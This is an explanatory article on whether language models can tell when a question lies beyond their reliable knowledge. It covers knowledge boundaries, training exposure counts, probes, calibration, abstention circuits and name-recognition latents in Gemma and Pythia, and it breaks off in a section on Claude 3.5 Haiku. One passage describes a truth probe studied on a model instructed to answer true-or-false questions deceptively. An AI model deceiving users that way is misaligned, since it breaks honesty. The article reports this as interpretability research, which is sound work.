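# Can a language model detect that a question lies outside its reliable competence?

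## What it means for a question to lie outside a model's competence

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, but their accuracy varies far more than their tone. A model may give a wrong date for a minor battle as fluently as the right date for a famous one. Researchers call such fluent false statements hallucinations. If a signal inside the model distinguished these cases, the model could decline the question, or an observer could flag the answer. Anyone looking for such a signal first has to define what it should indicate.

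Suppose someone asks a model what the capital of France is, which town a little-known nineteenth-century Egyptian poet came from, and whether the First World War would have broken out if the archduke's car had not taken a wrong turning in Sarajevo. Countless documents answer the first question. The answer to the second may appear in only one encyclopaedia article, but a reader who finds the article can check what the model said. Nobody can check an answer to the third, even though historians have written at great length about the origins of the war.

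A model's reliable competence is the range of questions it usually answers correctly. For facts, the line between those a model can recall correctly and those it cannot is usually called the knowledge boundary. In the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), Moxin Li and colleagues represent a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it, and write P(a | q) for the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. If P(a | q) exceeds a chosen threshold for every wording tested, the model knows the fact regardless of phrasing. If it exceeds the threshold for only some wordings, the knowledge is sensitive to the prompt. If it does so for none, the fact is unknown to that model. If no human has an answer, the set of pairs is empty and the matter is unknown to every model. The war question belongs in this last category. The poet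 question could fall into any of the other three, and because testers try only a few wordings, a failure may be due to the phrasing.

### Text and marked answers

Training has two main phases, and a subject can be much more common in the data for one than for the other. In pretraining, the developer's software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the text as true or false in this phase, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones.

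Later the model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning shifts its weights towards those that score well. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources for the score. A verifier returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, so it works only where a reference answer exists. A reward model, fitted beforehand to a large set of human preferences, scores the whole response and needs no reference. It can score an essay on the causes of a war, but the score reflects what people tended to prefer.

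Training exposure is how often a fact, name or subject appeared in the training text. Feedback density is how much the model's answers in a subject were marked or rewarded. The two can differ widely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, of which general web pages supplied 76.1%, code 6.89%, mathematical web pages 2.56% and encyclopaedic text 0.04%. Reinforcement learning for the version that reasons at length used 104,869 prompts, of which 29% were mathematics and 22% were coding. Code and mathematics sources thus make up under a tenth of the pretraining text but about half of the scored prompts, although the general web pages and academic papers in the pretraining mix also contain some mathematics.

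Olmo's answers are also graded differently depending on the task. A rule compares its mathematical answers with a reference, and its programs have to pass tests. For open-ended chat, another language model scores the quality of the response between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. An answer to the Sarajevo question could only be graded in this last way.

Mellum 2, another recent model, has a similar imbalance. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that code makes up 22% of its reinforcement learning prompts and mathematics 23% to 28%, while general knowledge questions make up 4% to 9%. The developers limited the share of general knowledge questions because they found that too much multiple-choice practice could harm instruction following. The mix also contains logic puzzles that a program generates on demand, each type with its own automatic checker, so the model gets plenty of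 feedback on material that may never have appeared in ordinary text.

However, feedback in one subject can also improve a model's performance in others. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model on chat prompts with a reward model, its score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% achieved by training on marked mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. On a benchmark of open-ended conversation, the mathematics-trained model won 29.9% of comparisons, against 61.2% for the chat-trained model. Feedback density in a subject is therefore only a rough guide to a model's competence in it.

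### Four things a detector might detect

A detector that separates the capital of France from the poet's home town could be responding to any of four properties:

- exposure: whether the model met the material in training;
- correctness: whether its answer will be right;
- consistency: whether it would give the same answer again;
- general difficulty: whether the question would defeat any model.

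The four usually agree on very famous and very obscure facts, so a test needs other cases to tell them apart.

A model may be unable to answer a question even if it saw the answer in training. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They labelled a fact known to a model if at least 75% of its answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown below that. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Developers of open models routinely train on Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen many of these articles and still could not answer, though the researchers did not observe the training data. A model may also answer correctly without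 having seen the answer, as when it adds two long numbers that no document has ever put together.

The same experiment separates correctness from general difficulty. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. Across model families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. For known facts it was only 0.16 to 0.61, so one model often misses a fact that another reliably recalls. Larger sets overlap more by chance, however, and relative to chance the known sets are more alike than the unknown sets. The raw overlap still matters for detection, because a list of one model's unknown facts can predict another model's failures without containing any information about that second model. Of the facts on such a list, 76% to 99% were also unknown to the second model.

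A weak model may reply "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia. The answer is consistent but wrong, yet some methods would count it as knowledge. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) use one program to generate questions for a target model and compute the entropy of each response, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. Their method is more likely to place a question inside the model's knowledge boundary when the entropy is lower, but the entropy calculation does not check whether the answer is correct.

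A model can also have high exposure to a topic and still answer inconsistently. It may have seen a famine discussed in thousands of documents that disagree about the number of deaths, and give a different figure each time. High exposure can also go with extreme general difficulty. Many books discuss the identity of Jack the Ripper, yet no model can supply it. Finally, a model can answer inconsistently even when a question is easy for every model. Asked to name a river in Europe, it may say the Danube once and the Loire the next time.

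### Hidden states and probes

Many of the candidate signals are found in the model's internal computation. A model passes the tokens of a question through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand, called the hidden state. Later layers take the hidden states of earlier ones as input, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token. A single number in a hidden state may not correspond to anything recognisable, but patterns across the list can carry information about the question.

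A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's hidden states. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. A researcher supplies labelled examples, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights without changing the model. If the labels record whether the model's answers are right, the result is a correctness probe.

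Aijaz and colleagues built a closely related probe to distinguish known facts from unknown ones. They ran 5,000 questions through each of three models, stopped before the first word of the answer, and fitted a probe to the hidden state of the last token. At layer 16 of 32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had excluded weakly known facts, so this result covers only clear cases.

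Probes can succeed for uninteresting reasons. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly just by memorising which words go with which label, and describes the standard safeguard, a control task with random labels. In the Arabic experiment, shuffling the labels lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, while question length alone gave at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60. Length and popularity are therefore poor explanations, but these checks do not show whether the probe picked up general difficulty or privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that other models' hidden states do not supply.

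### Ranking, calibration and abstention

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An example shows how to compute it and what it ignores. A model answers six questions, three correctly and three incorrectly, and gives a confidence for each answer.

| Answer | Original confidence | Raised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.98 |
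| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| **Mean confidence** | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC** | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in eight of them; the exception is the right answer at 0.6 against the wrong one at 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

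Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Six answers are too few to test this, but comparing averages gives a rough check. The model's mean confidence is 0.62 and its accuracy is 0.50, so it is somewhat overconfident. In the last column, every confidence is raised above 0.9 without changing the order. All nine comparisons come out as before, so the AUROC stays the same, but the gap between mean confidence and accuracy grows from 0.12 to 0.45. Conversely, a model that gave 0.5 for all six answers would match its accuracy exactly, but its confidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, also distinguish calibration from sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers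 from wrong ones.

The difference matters for abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Suppose the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.65. With the original scores, it attempts three questions and gets two right, and it would have got one of the three declined questions right. With the raised scores, it attempts all six and gets three wrong. A new cut-off between 0.95 and 0.96 would restore the earlier behaviour, but finding it requires a set of marked answers. Computing AUROC or calibration also requires such a set, so neither can be computed for the Sarajevo question alone.

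### Why readable information may go unused

Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" to 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English, even though its hidden states separated known from unknown facts so well. A probe's success shows that the hidden states contain this information. The model's later layers have different weights from the probe, trained for other purposes, and the information affects the answer only if those weights carry it through to the output. Researchers test for this by removing the probe's direction from the hidden state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

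*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested whether very small models that predict how to close nested brackets use the information a probe can find in them. A probe could estimate how deeply nested a bracket was, yet removing that information had almost no effect on accuracy. Cutting the one internal link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, from near 1. The depth information may not be entirely unused, since further tests suggested that it helps to set up that link.

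In a larger model, the latents that matter to a probe overlap only partly with those that matter to the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's hidden states into sparse autoencoder latents, which are learned directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Of the 100 latents most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing latents found in both groups reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of latents found only in the probe's group reversed about 6%, and removing random latents reversed 1%.

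A signal to abstain can also reach a model's output but be outweighed by a stronger signal to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and compared the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an "I don't know". The difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in the earlier layers had built up a preference for answering, which later components that favoured abstention often failed to reverse. The models also declined about a third of the answerable questions, so moving the cut-off would mostly replace one kind of error with the other. A small network given each component's contribution separately, before the model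 added them together, made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often. The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which may arise differently.

Models sometimes use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers warned a model that some multiple-choice questions might have no correct option and let it abstain. They estimated how the chance of abstention depended on the model's confidence on each question and the question's general difficulty, and report that confidence drives abstention even when difficulty is held fixed.

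## Whether training exposure leaves a readable trace

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appeared often in its training text. If its hidden states also carried a trace of how often a fact or name appeared there, developers could use that trace to warn users before the model answered. To look for such a trace, researchers need to know what text the model was trained on, which most developers keep secret. Much of this research therefore uses a few open models whose training text anyone can search, mainly the OLMo family and the Pythia family, which was trained on a collection called the Pile.

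### Frequency and recall

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They counted one occurrence of a fact for each sentence that contained both its subject and its object, such as Uganda and Kampala. They checked whether each model gave the true statement a higher probability than versions naming other cities. The models scored between 26% and 33% on facts counted fewer than 1,024 times, and between 79% and 89% on more frequent facts.

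In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts, asking about each in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its object. The chance of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of that count (correlation 0.93).

Despite this strong trend across many facts, document counts are a poor predictor of whether the model will recall a particular fact. The researchers predicted success for every English fact whose subject and object appeared together in at least 108 documents, the threshold that worked best, and failure for the rest. They were right 82% of the time. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. Seven of the errors were facts below the threshold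 that the model recalled, and the other roughly 200 were facts at or above it that the model missed.

In Arabic, where the best threshold was 3,485 documents, nearly all the errors were of the opposite kind, facts that the model recalled even though they fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute many of these successes to transfer from English, which a count of Arabic documents leaves out. As evidence, they show that the hidden states for these questions were closer to those for their English translations than they were for rare facts that the model missed.

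Models also forget facts during training. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tested one of them every 20,000 steps. Between tests, it lost some facts that had just appeared more than 1,000 times in its training data (5.2%) and learned some that had appeared ten times at most (8%). Frequency raises the odds that a model knows a fact, but even an exact count would be an imperfect guide to whether it will answer correctly.

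### What the counts miss

For most of these counts, researchers assume that a text states the fact linking a subject and an object if the two appear close together. A restaurant review that mentions both Paris and France therefore adds to the count for "Paris is the capital of France".

Searching for names also misses many mentions. An article on the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", while "Buffalo" elsewhere means a city or an animal. Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention in Wikipedia with the person or thing it referred to, using Wikipedia's own links, a program that matches names to entries and another that traces pronouns. This index found more correct passages than text search for 66% to 80% of the 1,000 names tested, depending on the search method it was compared with. Adding nicknames to the text search made it worse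 because many are ambiguous. As few as 27% of the passages it returned were about the right subject, compared with at least 97% for the labelled index.

Counts of whole sentences have the opposite weakness, because they require an exact match. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, points out that a curly quotation mark or a misplaced line break is enough to hide a copy, so the count is a minimum. The search tool also adds error. Many researchers use infini-gram, an index that returns the number of times a sequence of tokens occurs in a published corpus. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) notes that the index mainly splits text into tokens the way the model Llama 2 does. Counts for models that split text differently are approximate.

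One common remedy is to pool all the names for the same thing. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this for 215 countries and territories, counting "U.S.A." together with "United States", and finds that a few countries appear very often and most far less. But a pooled count hides differences between names that affect the model's answers. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about the same person under two names. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly answered that David Guetta was a DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test, that model got one answer right and the other wrong for 23.7% of such pairs.

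Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared and how often the person appeared under any name. Each count weakly predicted accuracy when the other was held fixed. For the same Pythia model, the correlation was 0.14 for the person's total count and 0.07 for the name's count. Text about someone under one name makes the model slightly more likely to answer correctly when they are called by another.

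### Estimating frequency from the model itself

An observer who cannot see the training text might still be able to estimate frequencies from the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried this with relations such as the one that links Miles Davis to the trumpet. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model starts from the hidden state of the name and passes it through many layers, until the final hidden state yields "trumpet". For some relations, a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result:

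o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state of the name at a middle layer, o is the final hidden state, W is a matrix that multiplies s, and b is a fixed vector added to the result. The researchers took eight examples of a relation, measured how small changes in s altered o, and averaged the results to obtain W and b. A relation is linear if the same W and b work for every example of it. To test this, they used W and b to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar", and recorded how often such edits worked.

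The edits worked better for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often in training, with a correlation of 0.82. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they succeeded more than 90% of the time once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile, and about 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made little difference whether the pairs appeared early or late in training.

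Merullo and colleagues then estimated frequency from linearity. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on relations not used in the fitting. Its estimate of how often the object appeared in the training text was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. The method also carried over to a model with different training text. A forest fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J was within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% without the measures of linearity and 31% for guessing the average frequency.

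Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the method estimated 5,826 from the question of who Prince William's mother was and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. It was also much weaker at estimating how often subject and object appeared together, which is closer to exposure to the fact itself, and there it barely beat guessing the average. Its inputs include the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so whoever uses it must already know the answer. It therefore cannot warn a user that a new question is unfamiliar, though it can help researchers study undisclosed training text.

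Later work also suggests that linearity reflects more than frequency. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured linearity as how often the simple formula reproduced a newer OLMo model's own answer. They also extracted what the model associates with a name in the neutral phrase "is known for". Using only these associations, and no counts from the training text, they predicted which of 28 relations were most nearly linear. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with measured linearity, where 1 means that the two orders agree perfectly.

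The same associations showed that the model can confuse an unfamiliar person with something familiar that shares their surname. For Rolf Thommessen, an obscure actor, the strongest association was a fragment of the word "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing.

### Real and invented names

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) directly tested whether a model's hidden states distinguish names that appeared in its training data from names that didn't. The title refers to Paul Grice, a philosopher who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can without going beyond what they know. Someone unsure which part of Australia the cyclist Allan Peiper comes from, for example, can say "Australia". The researchers wanted to know whether a model has the information it would need to fall back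 on a less specific answer like this.

The researchers took facts about people, companies and products from a dataset based on Wikipedia, covering eight relations such as where a person was born or who owns a product. For each real name, they used Google's Gemma 4 to generate substitutes with a similar background, so that Peiper's replacement would also sound Australian. To check that the invented names were unfamiliar, they looked up a sample of 500 real and 500 invented names per relation in the Pile. The median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared zero to two times.

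They then gave sentences containing these names to Pythia models of every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and took the hidden state at the last token of the name, where the model has processed the whole name but nothing after it. They trained a linear probe to predict from this hidden state whether the name was real or invented. They used four fifths of the examples for training and the rest for testing, rotating the groups so that every example was tested once. The probe did better than chance even on the smallest models, and its AUROC exceeded 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the model.

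This information had little effect on what the models wrote. Asked to continue a sentence about where someone was born, the models overwhelmingly named a specific place, whether the person was real or invented. Another language model, which agreed with human graders about 91% of the time, graded completions from two of the Pythia models. Small models gave a safe answer such as "his hometown" a higher probability than a wrong but specific one. Larger models did the reverse, although their hidden states best separated real names from invented ones.

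Pythia models are trained only to continue text, not to decline questions. Most sentences about birthplaces name a place, so the preference for specific answers may simply reflect the training text.

### Exposure or style

The two groups of names the probe is trained to separate differ in source as well as in whether they appeared in the model's training data. Gemma generated every invented name and may tend to produce certain surnames, tidy spellings or typical pairings of first name and surname. A probe could learn these patterns and score well without detecting exposure. Testing on held-out names doesn't rule this out, because Gemma generated those invented names too.

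Similar problems have misled researchers who try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that classifiers that never consult the model can often separate "seen" texts from "unseen" ones, for instance because the unseen texts are more recent. Nik Khah tested how much the choice of comparison texts matters, using the same model and twelve famous lines in both tests. The lines had a median of 1,192 copies in the training text of the model, an OLMo model. He tried to tell them from other sentences by the model's loss, which is lower when a text is easier to predict. The AUROC was 0.83 against copies of the lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 against modern sentences written for the study, although the difference is uncertain with only twelve lines.

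Even the altered copies were a flawed comparison. For less famous sentences from the middle of novels, the model assigned the original a higher probability than the altered version in over 90% of pairs. The gap was about the same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times. The model was mostly responding to the author's better choice of word, and would have done so even for a sentence it had not been trained on.

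To remove such differences, Nik Khah compared two models on the same sentence. A sentence from *Moby Dick* may have many copies in OLMo's training text and few in the Pile, or the reverse. If exposure leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies should predict the sentence with lower loss. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation between exposure and loss was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters. The negative sign was expected, but exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Loss gave strong evidence of exposure only for sentences with about a thousand copies or more. These sentences were famous and common in both collections, so the comparison could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

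To guard against this problem, Srinivas and colleagues matched the background of the names and verified a sample in the Pile. They did not report how well a classifier could do from the spelling of the names alone, which would show how much of the AUROC depends on the model's hidden states. The probe did worst on people and places, the group in which the most invented names turned out to exist in the Pile. This would be expected if the probe detected exposure, but a probe for style would struggle with these names too, because an invented name that happens to belong to a real person is probably an ordinary one. Better results in larger models are equally ambiguous, since larger models memorize more and also represent style in more detail.

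The faint trace in sentences does not settle whether the Pythia probe detects exposure either. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while loss is only one, and the typical real name appeared more often in the training data than the typical sentence from a novel. The probe may well detect exposure, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much of its success comes from that.

### Biographies with known exposure

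Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, avoided the problem of style by using invented people. A program combined 40 first names with 50 surnames to make 2,000 people, and gave each a birth year, a city, a street address, a moving date and a housemate. Suslov then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on questions and answers about 1,000 of them. After training, the model correctly answered all 384 training questions in a sample. The same program generated both groups, so the style of a name could not reveal whether the person was in the training set. However, the model could still have seen some names and details of the other people in false statements that it learned to reject.

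A small neural network then took the hidden state at the end of each question as input and predicted whether the question concerned people the model had been shown, people it hadn't, or a mixture. Suslov tried several versions, some of which also took the model's weights as input. Their overall accuracy was 67% to 69%, compared with 40% for always choosing the most common label. Using hidden states alone, the network correctly labelled about 70% of the questions about shown people and 74% of those about unshown people, but only 50% to 53% of the mixed ones. Adding the weights lowered the figure for mixed questions to about 45%. Because a single hidden state has to represent the whole question, a familiar person in a mixed question may obscure an unfamiliar one.

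The form of the question mattered even more. The simplest version of the network was right on 81% of questions that asked the model to confirm or reject a statement, such as whether Ada Dalewood was born in 1961. It was right on only 47% of open questions, the kind most chatbot users ask, such as what year she was born. Always choosing the same label would have scored 39% on these. The gap may be because a statement includes a detail the model can compare with what it has stored, while an open question gives only the name.

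These figures look far worse than the AUROC above 0.9 for the Pythia models, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Suslov's model is smaller than the Pythia models that did best. His network had three possible labels and used the final layer, whereas the Pythia signal was strongest before the middle layer. His names were also harder to tell apart, since shown and unshown people shared the same small stock of first names and surnames. However, his results may be somewhat too high, because he ran the experiment with only one random starting point and picked the best scores after seeing the test results. He also did not check how well the wording of a question alone would predict exposure.

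### Why exposure and correctness need separate labels

Suppose Suslov's model is asked 100 yes-or-no questions about people it was never shown, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". It would get about 50 right by guessing. A perfect exposure detector would mark all 100 as unfamiliar, so treating "unfamiliar" as a prediction of error would be wrong about half the time. Now suppose the model is asked 100 questions about people it was shown, and gets 10 wrong because it confuses two similar biographies. The detector would mark all 100 as familiar and miss all 10 errors.

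Training a probe only on whether the model's answers are correct labels lucky guesses the same way as remembered facts. If the labels instead record only whether a fact appeared in the model's training data, forgotten facts are grouped with remembered ones. With both labels, a researcher can see whether the probe follows correctness or exposure.

Suslov recorded exposure separately from correctness. A second network, which also read the hidden state at the end of the model's answer, sorted answers into "reliable", "questionable" and "no training evidence". It was 74% to 75% accurate, compared with 55% for a classifier that read only the text of the question and answer. Suslov labelled every answer about a person not shown in training "no training evidence", even if it was right, and every answer to a mixed question "questionable". The accuracy therefore reflects both exposure and correctness.

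### Text without feedback

The Pythia and biography experiments varied the text that a model saw, but not the feedback on its answers. The Pythia models were only pretrained, so they never received feedback on their answers. Suslov's model learned by imitating correct answers and never received a score for its own. It also practised more than 100 questions about each person it was shown and none about the others. A network that tells the two groups apart may be detecting this practice as well as the facts themselves.

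It is therefore unknown whether such a probe would classify a subject as familiar if the model had seen plenty of text about it but few graded answers, as might be the case for the causes of the First World War. To find out, a researcher could give a model identical text about two groups of invented people and then reward correct answers about only one group. A probe trained to recognise exposure should score both groups the same. If it scored the rewarded group as more familiar, it would also be detecting feedback.

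## How a model recognises a name and decides to answer

When a question contains an unfamiliar name, a chatbot can decline to answer or make something up. The probe on the Pythia models separated real names from invented ones, but those models had not been trained to decline questions, so the experiment could not show whether recognising a name affects that choice. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied the choice in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Gemma 2 has a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which Google also trained to decline some questions it cannot answer.

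### Latents that respond to names

The researchers looked for signs of recognition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, picked from a list of many thousands. Its first half takes the hidden state x and computes an activation for each direction, which it sets to zero unless it passes a threshold. Its second half adds the active directions back together:

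x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here d₁ is the first direction, a₁ is its activation, and b is a fixed vector. Training penalises both the gap between x and its rebuilt version and the number of activations above zero, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. Nobody chooses in advance what each latent will respond to, so researchers work it out from the text that activates it.

Ferrando and colleagues collected about 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had the model complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film or where a player was born. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, because a model can get a fact right by chance or have learned facts that the statements didn't cover.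 The labels also differ from those in the Pythia experiment, because a real and well-documented film counts as unknown if the model cannot recall anything about it.

They then took the hidden state at the last token of each name and recorded which latents fired. For each latent, they calculated a separation score:

separation score = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

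To score latents that respond to unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. If a latent fires on 60% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, its score for unknown players is 0.55. To find latents that work for names in general, they gave each latent its lowest score across the four types, so a latent that scored 0.55 on players but 0.10 on cities would get an overall score of 0.10. They also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

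In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26, and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers. The best known-name latent fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best unknown-name latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

As a check, the researchers tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

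| Model | Unknown-name latent fired | Known-name latent fired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name latent missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of their titles may have appeared in the training text anyway, for instance because an older song had the same name.

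The latents seem to depend little on how predictable the words are. Predictability could matter because "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", while the last word of an unfamiliar title usually isn't. But on ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability of the token (at most 0.07). Tokens on which the unknown-name latent fired did tend to be less probable than average, so predictability may still play a small part.

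### Raising and removing a latent

To find out whether these latents affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was answering 100 questions about unknown names. They raised a latent by adding its direction d to the hidden state, multiplied by a strength α:

x → x + αd

Raising the unknown-name latent made the model decline almost every question, and could even make it decline one about a famous basketball player. The latent was raised at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction.

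To remove the latent, the researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could add anything along the latent's direction. The model then declined far fewer questions. Raising the known-name latent made it decline only slightly fewer, although in one example this led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. For comparison, the researchers also raised ten random latents with the same strength.

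The autoencoders were trained on the base version, yet their latents affected abstention in the chat version. This suggests that Google's chat training used a recognition mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the known-name latent did not reduce abstention.

These changes were very large, with a strength α between 400 and 550 that made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. The results varied with the strength. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, an obscure basketball player, was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. With α at 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher values stray characters began to appear in its replies.

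Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a more extreme reversal in Qwen3-1.7B. One latent fired most strongly on text containing an AI system's disclaimers about itself. The unmodified model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of replies to questions about its identity. Increasing the latent's strength eventually reduced that rate to zero, and at an intermediate strength some replies sounded like a contemplative philosopher instead. The ordinary text that activates a latent is therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of steering strongly along its direction.

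### How recognition affects the retrieval of facts

To say which team Kawhi Leonard plays for, a model has to move information from his name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Attention heads do this by giving each earlier token a weight and copying information from it in proportion. Ferrando and colleagues traced this movement by replacing hidden states from a question about an unknown name with those from a question about a known one, and measuring how much the answer changed. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads copy facts from that token to the end of the prompt. For Kawhi Leonard, two of the later heads extracted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

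The later heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name latent on a known name reduced this weight, and raising the known-name latent on an unknown name increased it. The unknown-name latent may therefore contribute to abstention partly by limiting how many facts reach the position where the answer begins.

The evidence for this is good in the smaller model and less consistent in the others. The researchers compared each latent with ten random ones, this time with α at 100 for the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent reduced attention to the name significantly more than nine of the ten random latents did. In Gemma 2 9B, it beat only one random latent, although the second-best unknown-name latent beat nine.

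The latents had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Raising the unknown-name latent on a known name made "yes" less likely, but raising the known-name latent on an unknown name had only a slight effect.

### The default response in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model from 30 million features that resemble sparse autoencoder latents. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered others in producing the next word. They tested these graphs by changing the same features in the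 original model.

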